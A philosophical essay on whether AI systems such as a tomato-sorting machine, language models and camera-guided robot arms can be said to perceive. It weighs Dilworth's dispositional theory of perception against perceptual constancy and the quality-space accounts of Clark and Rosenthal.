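# Attributing perceptual states to AI systems from how they discriminate and act

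## Discrimination, perception and training: the terms of the question

To perceive is to take in facts about one's surroundings through the senses. People attribute perception to one another and to animals mostly on the evidence of which differences they respond to and what they then do. If a dog goes to a bowl of meat and ignores an empty one, that is good reason to think it smells or sees the meat. AI systems now respond to fine differences too, and some act on input from a camera. People dispute whether this evidence supports attributing perception to AI systems, because their responses come from training, often on text that people wrote.

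A sorting machine in a packing shed has a camera above a conveyor belt, a small neural network that processes the picture, and an arm that pushes ripe tomatoes into one crate and unripe ones into another. Someone asks a language model trained only on text whether orange is closer to red or to blue, and it correctly outputs "red". Both systems discriminate, meaning they respond differently to stimuli that differ in some respect. What, if anything, does each perceive?

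In the shed, light from the tomato reaches the camera, and a different tomato would have led to a different push. But the network may only measure how much red light arrives, in which case it would send an unripe tomato under a red lamp to the ripe crate. The language model has never had a camera. It answered correctly from a sentence containing the names of colours, although no orange or red thing acted on it.

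Whether a system has any perceptual states is a different question from which ones it has. Someone may be satisfied that the sorter perceives but still be unable to tell whether it perceives ripeness, redness or the strength of a signal, since these normally occur together in the shed. Animals raise the same problem. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a state in a frog's brain that flies, and occasionally bees, set off. When a bee sets it off, the frog is making a mistake if the state is about flies, but not if it is about flies-or-bees. A complete list of what the frog can tell apart would not settle which of these the state is about.

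Discrimination is also fallible evidence of ability. Millière and Buckner apply cognitive scientists' distinction between performance and competence to language models. A system can succeed on a test because the test items were in its training data, or because it relies on a superficial cue that correlates with the right answer. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

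### Sensing, perceiving, judging and experiencing

A system senses something when one of its sensors registers it. A sensor is a device or organ that turns a physical stimulus into a signal the system can use. A thermostat senses temperature in this way. Perceiving also requires a state, produced through sensory input, that presents or represents something in the environment. The philosopher Tyler Burge draws the line between sensing and perceiving at perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a property as the same while the sensory signal from it varies, as when a white shirt looks white both indoors and outdoors.

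The difference shows up in DB, a patient with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Phillips and Block debate whether people ever perceive without consciousness, and Phillips cites a study in which DB matched coloured stimuli purely by the wavelength of the light. DB could tell the stimuli apart, but by Burge's standard he sensed the light without perceiving the colours of things.

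Judging is coming to a view about how things are, and it need not involve the senses at the time. One can judge that a war ended long ago, or that a number is prime. Nes, Sundberg and Watzl (2021), in *The perception/cognition distinction*, review attempts to say how perceiving differs from judging. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who know that the lines are equal still see them as unequal, so their perception conflicts with their judgement. The philosopher Jacob Beck distinguishes the two by stimulus-dependence, meaning that the stimulus now reaching the senses causally sustains a perceptual state, while a judgement can outlast that stimulus. Someone who looks away from a ripe tomato stops seeing it but may still believe that it is ripe.

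Nes and colleagues raise two difficulties for this proposal. First, a hallucination seems perceptual even though no stimulus sustains it. Beck answers that the hallucination still comes from a mechanism whose function is to depend on stimuli. Second, some thoughts also depend on a present stimulus, such as the thought that *that* thing over there is a bargain. Beck replies that only the "that" in the thought has the function of depending on the stimulus, whereas in perception the attribution of a property, such as red or square, has that function too. Stimulus-dependence is a useful mark of perception, but it has to be defined using a notion of function, which is itself contentious for machines.

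Conscious experience is what perceiving feels like to the perceiver, such as what it is like to see red. People with blindsight report no experience of stimuli in part of their visual field. *Have I Been Touched?*, a review of research on tactile awareness, recounts that when pressed to guess, they can still point to a stimulus there or tell which way it moves.

Experiments on people with intact brains suggest the same thing. In one that Phillips discusses, Norman, Akins and Kentridge asked participants to name the colour of a patch. Another patch, the prime, appeared just before it, and the illumination changed between the two. The prime therefore matched the later patch in either surface colour or the wavelength of the reflected light, but never both. Participants answered about 25 milliseconds faster when the surface colours matched, which suggests that their visual systems had allowed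 for the change of light. This advantage persisted even when they could not detect the prime.

It is far from settled whether these are cases of unconscious perception. Phillips accepts that the experiment is arguably good evidence of an unconscious representation of surface colour, but he denies that it is evidence of perception by the person, since nothing suggests that the representation is available outside the visual system to guide what the person chooses to do. On a rival reading of blindsight, patients have weak conscious vision and report it cautiously. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, blindsight seems to disappear in studies that offer patients a four-level scale of clarity, although the paper does not deny that unconscious perception is possible.

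Part of the trouble is how researchers measure awareness. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025) explain in *New methods, old questions* that a researcher who relies on participants' reports will count a correct guess about an "unseen" stimulus as unconscious perception, while one who treats any above-chance discrimination as awareness will count the same guess as conscious. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus*, Phillips doubts that better measurement alone can end the dispute over blindsight, because the parties lack a shared theory of how sensitivity and response bias relate to consciousness.

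Some philosophers hold that perception requires consciousness, but that claim needs an argument. Participants in the debate use constancy and what a representation is available for as evidence of perception, and reports and confidence ratings as evidence of consciousness. Perception and experience must therefore be established separately, even if they turn out always to occur together in humans. Showing that a machine perceives would leave open whether it feels anything.

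### Lasting dispositions and temporary states

A disposition, such as solubility, is a readiness to respond in a certain way if certain conditions hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) connects "this is soluble" with "this would dissolve if put into water". Being put into water is the stimulus condition, and dissolving is the manifestation. An object need not actually behave in any particular way to have a disposition, so salt in a cupboard is soluble even if nobody ever wets it.

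A thing's behaviour can hide a disposition it has or suggest one it lacks. A fragile glass in thick packing is still fragile, even though it does not break when someone strikes it. The philosopher David Lewis gives the example of a styrofoam dish that is not fragile. If someone struck it, a man within earshot who hates the sound would tear it to pieces. To know which dispositions a thing has, one needs to know something about how the stimulus leads to the outcome.

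Neural networks acquire their dispositions in training. A network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a numerical weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, applies a function to the sum and passes on the result. During training, an algorithm measures how much the output differs from the target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over millions or billions of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. An input passes through the layers and produces a pattern of activity that depends on both the input and the weights, so different inputs produce different patterns.

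A trained disposition is a lasting tendency stored in the weights, while an input-caused state is temporary activity that the current input produces. At night, when the camera is off, the tomato sorter still has its trained disposition to push red things to one side, but no tomato is causing a state in it. When a tomato passes under the lens in the morning, it causes such a state for a fraction of a second.

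The language model fits the distinction less neatly. The typed question, a sentence about colours, causes temporary activity in the model, so it does have input-caused states. But it has no state that a colour has caused through a sensor. It answers correctly because of what training on text has left in its weights.

Trained dispositions do not by themselves rule out perception. Animals also have lasting dispositions, from evolution and learning, so if these disqualified a machine, they would disqualify every animal too. A sleeping person is still able to tell red from green, just as dry salt is still soluble. Human vision also depends on such dispositions while it is operating. Nes and colleagues describe the view that perceptual systems interpret the signal from the sense organs using a limited store of information of their own, for instance when they construct shape from shading. The disagreement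 is over what else perception needs, and whether training is the right kind of history to supply it.

### How the systems are built

A text-only language model is a network trained to predict text, with no image, sound or other sensor input. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and a mechanism called attention repeatedly adjusts that list based on the other tokens in the passage. The model uses the adjusted numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, it adds a likely token to the passage and repeats the computation. Millière and Buckner describe how developers first train such a model on a vast corpus of text and code, and then on sample conversations and human rankings of its responses. They warn against inferring that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else, because a system's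 training objective does not fully describe what the system does. If they are right, the training objective alone does not rule out perception in these models, though this is not evidence that they perceive.

Vision-language models take images as well as text and answer in text. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) lays out the template most of them follow. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into numerical vectors, a connecting layer converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question.

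In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind in which the contributions of stored weights and present images are unusually easy to separate. They connected GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters and no vision, to a ready-made vision encoder with about 400 million. They trained only the connecting layer, which has about 50 million parameters, and left the other two parts unchanged. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images, the combined system scored 56.8 per cent. Without the images it scored 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.2 for random guessing. A large part of the score therefore came from the wording of the questions and the information already stored in the weights. The other 14.5 points depended on the activity caused by the images, since the weights were the same in both conditions.

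On a related test, images raised accuracy in accounting from 36.7 to 56.7 per cent, but in art the system did slightly better without them. Lee and colleagues also found that a simple classifier, given only the output of the connecting layer, could separate an object from its background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the activity caused by the image already carried information about the scene before it reached the language model, whose own weights came from text.

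Systems with cameras and motors also produce outputs that move things. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) defines a vision-language-action model as one that takes an observation and an instruction at each moment and outputs a low-level command. The observation is typically camera images, sometimes with signals about the robot's own position. The instruction might be to pick up a cup, and the command might set a joint velocity or move the gripper. In symbols, aₜ = π(oₜ, l), where aₜ is the command, or action, at time t, oₜ is the observation at that time, l is the instruction and π is the trained network. The network stays the same throughout the task while the observation changes.

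These models' dispositions come from training on more than text. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists robot movements under human remote control, video of people, simulation and the robot's own attempts among the training data. The link between seeing and moving can be looser than the formula suggests. Many of the models compute only a few times a second, while the robot needs commands tens of times a second, so the network usually issues a batch of future actions at once. The arm may therefore briefly carry out movements computed from an outdated image.

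### Five positions and three disputed points

Five positions compete over what would make any of these systems a perceiver:

- The dispositional position, which the philosopher John Dilworth developed, is that a system perceives an object when the object causes it to acquire a disposition towards that object.
- On the quality-space position, what makes a sensory state the state it is, such as a sensation of orange, is its place in an ordering of states by how easily the corresponding stimuli can be told apart.
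- Defenders of the constancy position reply that telling stimuli apart is not enough, and that a perceiver must represent a property as the same while the signal from it varies.
- The functional-history position ties what a state represents to what evolution, learning or training selected it to do.
- According to the mimicry position, human-like responses are weak evidence of perception in a system that people made or selected to resemble humans.

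Three questions are in dispute. The first is whether a model trained only on text that orders colours or sounds much as people do thereby has anything sensory. The second is how to interpret a vision-language model that answers questions about an image it was never given. The third is whether two systems that tell exactly the same stimuli apart must be in the same perceptual states, or whether their internal workings can make those states different.

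## The dispositional view: perceiving as acquiring a disposition towards a cause

On the dispositional view, to perceive a thing is to become ready to respond to it because the thing has affected a sense organ or sensor. A dog that sees meat becomes ready to eat it, and a pedestrian who sees a car coming becomes ready to step back.

In 1961 David Armstrong proposed an earlier theory based on belief instead of readiness to act. He held that perceiving is acquiring beliefs about one's surroundings through the senses. For example, to see a ripe tomato is to come to believe that a red, round thing is there. The theory allows for error because the belief may be false. George Pitcher's 1971 theory ties perceiving more closely to behaviour. In *The Reflexive Theory of Perception* (2005), John Dilworth lists it among the behavioural theories he hopes to improve on.

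Dilworth drops the requirement of belief. He thinks that when a driver swerves to miss an oncoming car, her seeing the car may consist in little more than becoming ready to swerve. On a traditional account, she first identifies the car, judges it dangerous, weighs her options and decides to swerve. Dilworth argues that natural selection would have favoured animals that skipped these steps, because they reacted faster. Dropping belief also makes the theory easier to apply to machines, since a machine might be ready to act without believing anything.

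The computer scientist John McCarthy had already argued, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. It can be useful even when the complete program is available, because an observer usually cannot see the program's current state, and simulating the program might take a billion times too long. An engineer can also often trace a fault by asking what the program falsely believes before looking for the lines of code responsible. McCarthy wrote, "Machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs," and he wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, without first deciding whether a machine has a mind.

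McCarthy's argument is about belief, and it shows mainly that describing machines as having beliefs is convenient. He judges a definition of belief for a machine by whether it agrees with our own ideas of what the machine would believe. Dilworth wants a criterion that depends less on the observer, based on a causal structure that a machine either has or lacks.

### Dilworth's definition

Dilworth calls his theory reflexive because the disposition points back at whatever caused it. He gives the fullest definition in *A Naturalistic, Reflexive Dispositional Approach to Perception* (2005). Let Z be an organism or device, z₁ one of its sensory subsystems, and X an object or property. Z perceives X just in case two conditions hold:

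1. X causally affects z₁.
2. z₁ causes Z to acquire some disposition related to X.

Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. A disposition is related to X if acting on the disposition would involve some causal interaction with X. The action can come later. A predator that sees prey on the horizon cannot eat it yet, but the predator acquires a disposition to eat the prey once it is close enough. The interaction also does not have to involve contact. An animal that flees a predator affects the predator by depriving it of a meal.

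Without the sensory subsystem, the definition would count far too many things as perceivers. When one billiard ball strikes another, the first causes the second to push back on it. A magnet magnetises an iron bar, which then attracts the magnet. Nobody thinks that the ball or the bar perceives anything. Dilworth therefore requires z₁ to be "functionally distinctive", meaning it must work differently with respect to X from the way the whole device does. Gluing the iron bar to a piece of wood does not produce a perceiver, because the combination only does what the iron does. But a spaceship might use a piece of iron to detect a magnet on a space station. The iron's slight pull triggers a much more powerful response in the whole ship, which fires its engines to dock there. Dilworth holds that this ship perceives the magnet.

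Dilworth's main argument for the definition is that all the evidence of perception that other people can check is behavioural, so the simplest theory identifies perception with dispositions to behave. In *Naturalized Perception Without Information* (2004), he imagines an animal that turns its head towards a nearby predator. We accept that it perceived the predator if it then freezes or flees, but we withdraw the claim if it does nothing about the predator despite being able to move.

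The conclusion does not follow from the evidence alone. A doctor may diagnose an infection from symptoms alone, but the infection is still distinct from the symptoms. Dilworth also argues from evolution that a sense organ that never affected behaviour could not have helped any animal survive. This is a good reason to expect perception in general to affect behaviour, but a weaker reason to think that every act of perceiving includes a readiness to behave.

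### How the output picks out what is perceived

Dilworth (2006), in *A reflexive dispositional analysis of mechanistic perception*, applies the definition to a series of machines. The simplest is a closed-circuit television system that records whatever passes its cameras. The cameras are sensors, but the system does not become ready to do anything about the people it films, so it perceives nothing. A guard who watches the tape may perceive them, using the system as an extension of her eyes.

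He then adds software that reads the number plates of speeding cars, looks up the owners and posts them fines. He argues that the system now acquires a disposition towards the owner and has perceived the speeding car. The example fits the definition less well than he suggests. The car affected the camera, but the fine goes to the owner, who may not have been driving. This counts as perceiving the car only if fining its owner is a way of interacting with the car.

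Dilworth concedes that such bureaucratic systems are not the most intuitive examples. He prefers an art gallery whose security system detects an intruder at night and lowers steel shutters to hold him until the police arrive. Here the person who triggers the sensor is also the one the shutters trap.

Another pair of cases concerns which system does the perceiving. A robotic car senses that its oil is low, drives to a garage and refills itself, so the car perceives its oil level. In a variant, the car has the same gauges but doesn't use them. Equipment at the garage reads the gauges and pours in the oil. Dilworth holds that the garage equipment does the perceiving in the variant, even though the sensors are in the car, because the equipment, not the car, becomes ready to act.

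The simplest perceiver on Dilworth's list is a furnace with a thermostat. When the thermostat senses that the room is too cold, the furnace turns on and warms the room. Dilworth counts this as perception just as much as any more complicated case, so he draws the line between sensing and perceiving much lower than Burge does.

These verdicts rest on Dilworth's answer to an old problem about causal chains. When someone looks at a red cup, light travels from the cup to her retina, which sends signals along the optic nerve. The signals vary with the light on the retina just as reliably as they vary with the surface of the cup. A theory based only on the input therefore has trouble explaining why she sees the cup and not the light, because the input is related in the same regular way to every link in the chain. Dilworth's answer is that she becomes ready to act towards the cup, for example by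 picking it up, but not towards the light on her retina.

Suppose the machine in the gallery has a sensor that picks up sound. If the sensor closes the shutters, the machine perceives the intruder. If the same sound makes the sensor drive only a noise-cancelling device, the machine perceives ambient sound, whatever made it. The input is identical in both cases, so Dilworth concludes that the output determines what the machine perceives.

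Dilworth argues that the disposition is towards this intruder in particular, even though the shutters would close on anybody, and compares this to the case of James, who is ready to marry anyone with certain characteristics. Janice is the first such person he meets, so he marries her. Similarly, the disposition is towards tonight's intruder because that person set off the system and is the one inside.

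This answer settles which individual the system perceives, but not which of that individual's properties. The shutters would trap a cleaner working late as well as a thief, so the output doesn't show whether the system perceives an intruder, a person or a loud moving thing. The tomato sorter described earlier has the same limitation. Its arm pushes the tomato and does nothing to the light, which is a reason to say that it perceives the tomato. But the tomato it pushes is both red and ripe. In *Research Initiatives*, an overview of his work, Dilworth explains the perception of a property as a disposition to classify the object as having that property. That does not help here, because sorting by colour and sorting by ripeness give the same result as long as the ripe tomatoes are the red ones.

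### Perceivers who cannot act, or have no reason to

A paralysed person can watch what goes on in a room without moving. Dilworth replies that she still acquires dispositions, and that paralysis only stops her from acting on them, just as salt on a planet without water is soluble but never dissolves.

The comparison works best for temporary paralysis. Salt on the dry planet lacks only water, whereas permanent paralysis may destroy the nerves that movement depends on, which is more like altering the salt itself. The patient would still act if surgeons repaired the damage, but a passive television system would also shut intruders in if somebody wired it to shutters, and Dilworth denies that it perceives. He therefore needs a principled difference between repairing an ability and adding a new one.

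People also see things they can do nothing about, such as stars and distant mountains. Dilworth replies that a disposition can be real even if it never shows itself, so a stargazer may still have one towards the stars. Dilworth adds that people often look at distant things for the sake of something else, as when a driver looks at the mountains to judge how far there is to go. The driver then has a disposition concerning the journey, which Dilworth counts as perceptual in a broader sense, provided that a disposition towards the mountains accompanies it.

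Pointing at something and naming its colour also counts as behaviour towards it, so a stargazer who could point out a star has a disposition towards it. This makes the objection much easier to answer, but it also makes the theory hard to test. Dilworth warns that theories of this kind risk being empirically empty unless they are restricted, and he restricts his own by requiring that the disposition be towards its own cause. If anyone who sees a thing automatically becomes ready to point at it, this requirement rules out little for people. It restricts claims about machines more, because engineers can usually establish what a machine would do.

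### Known illusions

The standard objection to treating belief as part of perception comes from illusions that the perceiver recognizes as illusions. If seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal meant acquiring the belief that they are unequal, someone who knew they were equal would hold two contradictory beliefs at once.

Quilty-Dunn, in *Believing in Perceiving*, accepts that consequence and tries to show that it is harmless. He defends a theory, dating back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, that perceptual experience combines a sensory state with a belief. One of his examples is the Ames room, which is built so that a woman standing in one corner looks nearly twice as tall as a man in another. Someone who knows the trick, he suggests, still forms the belief that she is taller. Perceptual beliefs form automatically and can persist even when the person does not endorse them.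 This makes evolutionary sense, because an animal that stopped to consider whether a tiger was plausible would be slower to escape it. Quilty-Dunn also points out that a belief may still be a belief when a special circumstance, such as aphasia, prevents it from affecting speech or action.

A dispositional theorist can similarly argue that a viewer who knows about the illusion may still be disposed to judge the lines unequal, but that this knowledge stops them from doing so, just as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking.

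Dilworth instead argues in *Perception, Introspection and Functional Consonance* (2006) that perceptual dispositions and beliefs must agree. According to a post on the philosophy blog The Space of Reasons, he holds that a viewer who already knows the Müller-Lyer lines are equal is disposed to classify them as unequal only for a moment, until that knowledge displaces the disposition. The post objects that the lines still look unequal after that. If perceiving them as unequal requires the disposition, they should stop looking unequal once it is gone.

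The post adds a case that doesn't depend on prior knowledge. Someone who has never heard of refraction looks at a stick half under water while running her fingers along it. It looks bent but feels straight. On Dilworth's account, she should be disposed to classify it as bent and also disposed to classify it as straight, but he holds that nobody can have two such conflicting dispositions at once.

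Dilworth offered two provisional replies in a comment under the post. First, how things seem need not dispose a person to classify them, and when it doesn't, she only seems to perceive the lines as unequal. Second, conflicting dispositions can be conditional. For example, someone may be inclined to buy a car because it is fast and inclined not to because it is expensive, and then deliberate to decide what to do.

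The first reply protects the definition by treating how the lines look as something other than a disposition, so the theory no longer accounts for part of what it appeared to explain. This is a problem for the perception of properties. It is much less of a problem for the perception of objects, since the viewer acquires plenty of dispositions towards the lines themselves, such as to point at them or measure them. The same problem could arise with a robot. Suppose its vision network classifies a shadow as a step, but a stored map overrides the network and the robot keeps moving. The robot perceives a step if a suppressed disposition is enough, but not if the disposition has to govern what the whole system would do.

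### Is a thermostat too simple?

The philosopher John Searle ridiculed McCarthy's view of thermostats. In a 1983 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy replied that it had three: that the room was too hot, too cold or just right. Many people would also ridicule the claim that a furnace perceives the cold.

Dilworth replies by listing what such a machine lacks. The gallery does not know or believe that it has caught anyone. It has no access to its own perceptions, does not interpret its data as showing that an intruder is present, and cannot consider what would be best to do. He suggests that a complete list would contain every reason people have for denying that the machine perceives, and that these reasons would all concern abilities that accompany perception in humans rather than perception itself.

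That last claim is disputable, because some reasons for denying that a thermostat perceives do concern perception itself. Burge's standard is perceptual constancy, which a simple thermostat lacks because it only reacts to the signal. Dilworth grants that constancy needs explaining, and he adds a separate theory to the dispositional one to explain it.

In his 2006 paper, he argues only that the reflexive theory is the best available account of simple mechanical perception. He leaves open the possibility that there are two kinds of perception. The low-level kind, found in earthworms and furnaces, would consist of causal interaction and carry no information. In the high-level kind, found in humans, perceivers would take in information and decide separately what to do about it. He calls this a sensible fallback position, although elsewhere he argues that the reflexive theory covers the high-level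 kind as well. On the fallback position, we can use the dispositional view to conclude that a machine has low-level perception, but not to decide whether it has the high-level kind.

### The fly in the gallery

A perceiver can get things wrong, so a theory of machine perception needs an account of machine error. Dilworth describes four faults. The traffic system starts fining every driver it photographs, speeding or not. The gallery's security system becomes so sensitive that it lowers the shutters and calls the police when it detects a buzzing fly. The car refills its oil when the tank is nearly full. A furnace programmed to switch on at 70 degrees doesn't do so until the room has cooled to 65.

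He observes that the sensors may be working as before in all four cases. In the gallery, only the later processing has changed, so quiet sounds now trigger a response that used to require louder ones. He concludes that a system's output determines both what it perceives and whether it perceives correctly.

This explains what has changed but not why the new behaviour is a mistake. The fly affects the sensor, the sensor closes the shutters, and the fly is shut in. By the definition, the gallery has perceived the fly, and nothing in the definition makes that a misperception. To call it one, we have to add that the system should close its shutters only for human intruders, a standard that comes from the people who installed it. Similarly, waiting for 65 degrees is a mistake only because someone set the furnace to 70. If the owner had wanted a cooler room, the same behaviour would be correct.

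Dilworth explains human error with the example of a person sorting coloured objects into bins. If she puts a red object in the green bin, her disposition is towards the object's actual colour, red, but she falsely believes that it is towards green. He cannot explain an error by the gallery this way, because on his own account the gallery has no beliefs. He also holds that standards of correctness apply only to some perceptual responses. An animal's readiness to eat food is normally neither correct nor incorrect, but if it tries to eat a pile of stones, the best explanation may be that it has mistaken them for food.

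Other philosophers derive the standard from what a state or mechanism evolved to do. Dilworth rejects this for machines because, he argues, they have no evolutionary history, although training might supply a comparable one. In later work, summarised in his overview, he no longer tries to explain truth in purely causal terms. That fits the difficulty with the fly, since a purely causal description of the gallery does not include the notion of a mistake.

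### A robot reaching for a cup

A robot arm with a camera, controlled by a vision-language-action model, is a more current test case than a gallery. Someone puts a cup on the table and instructs the robot to pick it up. Light from the cup reaches the camera, which satisfies the first condition. The camera's signal produces activity in the network, and the arm becomes ready to reach for the cup's location. If the cup had been further left, the arm would have become ready to reach further left. The camera does no reaching, so it is functionally distinctive in Dilworth's sense. By his definition, the robot therefore perceives the cup. If the camera's signal only adjusted the camera's own exposure, the system would at most perceive how bright the scene was, much as the noise-canceller perceives only sound.

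Training made the robot able to do this, but it did not give the robot a perception of this cup. It left in the weights a lasting disposition to acquire other dispositions, so that when the robot is given an instruction and an image of a cup, its arm becomes set to reach. Like the tomato sorter at night, the robot keeps that lasting disposition with its camera off, but no cup is then giving it a new one. The word "acquire" in Dilworth's definition marks this difference. If having dispositions towards cups were enough, a trained robot would perceive cups all the time, even when stored in the dark.

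Dilworth's 2004 version of the theory suggests a test, because it requires a perceiver's dispositions towards X to differ from those it would have if it were not perceiving X. A researcher could place one copy of the robot in front of a cup and another, with the same weights, in front of a bare table. Anything that only the first copy is ready to do would be due to the cup. The experiment with GLM-5.2 made a similar comparison, with and without images.

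The training images were also caused by real cups, which reflected light into cameras, and the images changed the robot's weights. This does not mean the finished robot perceives those cups, since its trained disposition is towards cups in general and it may never encounter the ones in the pictures. But if the robot keeps practising on one cup with its own camera and gets better at grasping that particular cup, then the cup has caused a lasting disposition towards itself through the robot's sensor, which counts as perceiving under the definition and is also learning.

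In one formulation, from 2005, Dilworth wrote that X must cause Z to "acquire or activate" a disposition. The cup could therefore give the robot a new, short-lived readiness to reach, or activate one that was already in the weights. Either way the cup has to act on the camera, so the robot in the cupboard still perceives nothing.

Acquiring a disposition also differs from keeping it. Because many of these robots carry out movements in batches, the arm may keep reaching for a moment after someone takes the cup away. The arm still has a disposition that the cup caused, but the cup no longer affects it. If perceiving is acquiring a disposition, as defined here, the leftover movement is an after-effect of perceiving the cup.

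The text-only language model that answered "red" earlier does not perceive orange. It fails the first condition for colours because no colour reached it through a sensor. One could argue that it perceives the typing, since the keystrokes cause it, through the keyboard, to become ready to respond to them, and a perceiver can use another device's sensors, as in the garage example.

### Which dispositions count

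Theories of this kind differ over whether behaviour is enough. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) sort dispositional theories of belief and desire by the dispositions they include. Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to act. Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter further mental states, as when one belief leads to another. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences. Behaviourism includes only behavioural dispositions. Narrow dispositionalism may add cognitive dispositions but excludes phenomenal ones, and wide dispositionalism includes all three.

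These distinctions also apply to perception. If only behaviour counts, the robot perceives the cup because of what its arm is ready to do, and any two systems with the same behavioural dispositions must perceive the same things, however they work inside. Dilworth's theory is narrow but leans towards behaviour. He allows that a perceptual state may include dispositions to classify or to draw inferences, but insists on at least one disposition to overt behaviour.

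A narrow theory without that requirement would handle some of the objections better. A permanently paralysed person who can see the room still forms beliefs and memories about it, so there would be no need to credit her with a readiness to move. Researchers applying the theory would also have to look beyond the movements of the robot's arm. If the robot stored a record that a cup is on the table and later used that record in planning, the cup would have caused a cognitive disposition as well as a movement.

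Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe software agents that work somewhat like this in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent keeps its observations as sentences in a memory file, and a language model uses the file to plan the agent's day. One agent with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited the other residents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, under narrow dispositionalism, such agents have beliefs and desires. That would not show that the agents perceive the town, since their observations arrive as text descriptions and no sensor is involved. A system could therefore meet a narrow standard for belief without meeting Dilworth's standard for perception. Dilworth also allows for perception without belief, since he holds that a furnace perceives but has no beliefs.

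A wide theory would make perception depend partly on consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that a being with only some of the dispositions typical of belief is a borderline believer. By analogy, a robot that reached for cups but had no experiences would be a borderline perceiver. So would a person with blindsight who points correctly at a light, if she really has no experience of it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the wide view of belief, arguing that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. A defender of the wide view could answer that the aliens' behaviour would also be evidence of experience, so we would be less unsure about their consciousness than the example supposes.

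## The quality-space view: identifying sensory states by what can be told apart

Orange looks more like red than like green, and a lemon tastes more like a lime than like a potato. On the quality-space view, relations like these make each sensory state the state it is. The sensation of orange is the one that lies between the sensations of red and yellow, far from that of turquoise. The philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal have both developed the view. Dilworth's theory left open which of an object's properties a system perceives, and the quality-space view addresses that question.

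Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, defines a quality space as an ordering of the qualities that a sense presents, in which more similar qualities lie closer together. He separates two things that people call qualities. Redness is a property that an apple appears to have, not a property of the sensation. The sensation has some other property that makes the apple look red and not blue. Clark calls this property red*, using a notation from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. The properties of sensations form the same pattern as the colours, so orange* lies between red* and yellow*. Rosenthal calls a property like red* a mental quality.

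### Building a space from small differences

Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, explains how a researcher could in principle construct such a space from behaviour. He relies on just noticeable differences. Two stimuli are just noticeably different for a person if she can tell them apart but could not do so if they were physically any closer. The procedure has four steps:

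1. Start with any stimulus, such as an orange patch, and find the smallest physical change that the person can detect. People answer inconsistently near the limit, so the researcher presents each pair many times and requires the person to indicate a difference on a set percentage of trials.
2. Do the same from the new patch, and keep going in every direction (redder, paler, darker) until a further change produces something the person cannot perceive at all. That is an edge of the space.
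3. Arrange the stimuli so that each one lies next to those that are just noticeably different from it. The number of steps between two stimuli measures how different they are for this person.
4. Assign a mental quality to each position. Rosenthal holds that two stimuli a person can tell apart must cause different mental qualities in her, so the map of the stimuli is also a map of her qualities.

Mapping all the colours this way would take far too long, so researchers usually ask people which of two samples is more like a third, and then use multidimensional scaling to find the arrangement that best fits the answers. Rosenthal accepts this as a shortcut but not as a foundation, because he distrusts people's judgements about how similar their own sensations are. People can easily say that orange is closer to red than to green, but find it much harder to say whether red is closer to turquoise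 or to forest green. An animal cannot answer such questions at all, although a trainer can teach it to respond differently to two stimuli.

Rosenthal directs this criticism at Clark, who wants to define each quality by its similarity to the others without mentioning any stimuli. Clark leaves the stimuli out because the same stimulus can look different to different people. If Otto and Sally, who both have normal colour vision, each pick the chip that looks pure green, neither yellowish nor bluish, they will reliably pick different chips, and Otto's choice may look bluish to Sally. No single chip defines pure green for both of them, but each has some chip that looks pure green, and pure green stands in the same relations to the other colours for both. Clark compares this to anatomy, where we can identify a thigh bone by its place in the skeleton even though everyone's has a slightly different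 shape.

Rosenthal accepts that people differ, and concludes that each person has a slightly different set of mental qualities. For him, a mental quality is whatever enables a person to tell one stimulus from its nearest neighbours, so his account has to refer to stimuli.

### Distances and dimensions

Suppose a person can tell apart three stimuli, A, B and C. There are 3 just-noticeable steps from A to B, 4 from B to C, and 7 from A to C. These distances fit on a line, with A at 0, B at 3 and C at 7. The stimuli might differ for her only in loudness.

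Now suppose that A and C are only 5 steps apart. If A is at 0 and B is at 3 on a line, C must be at 7 or −1 to be 4 steps from B, which puts it 7 steps or 1 step from A, not 5. On a plane, we can put B at (0, 0), A at (3, 0) and C at (0, 4), so that the distance from A to C is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The stimuli must therefore differ for this person in at least two independent ways, such as hue and brightness. A fourth stimulus might require a third dimension. For example, four stimuli that are all equally far from one another form a triangular pyramid, which does not fit on a plane.

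Rosenthal acknowledges that in actual tests, stimulus A may be just noticeably different from stimulus B when B is not just noticeably different from A. Researchers have to adjust for such irregularities before they can map the quality space.

The number of dimensions of a quality space is evidence about what is inside the perceiver. Clark's example is Thomas Young's 1801 inference about colour vision. People can match any coloured light by mixing three suitable lights, so Young inferred that the eye probably has three kinds of colour receptor. Scientists have since identified them as three types of cone. Clark generalises that a perceiver's internal states must differ in at least as many ways as her discriminations require. If some stage between the eye and the response loses the difference between two stimuli, no later stage can recover it.

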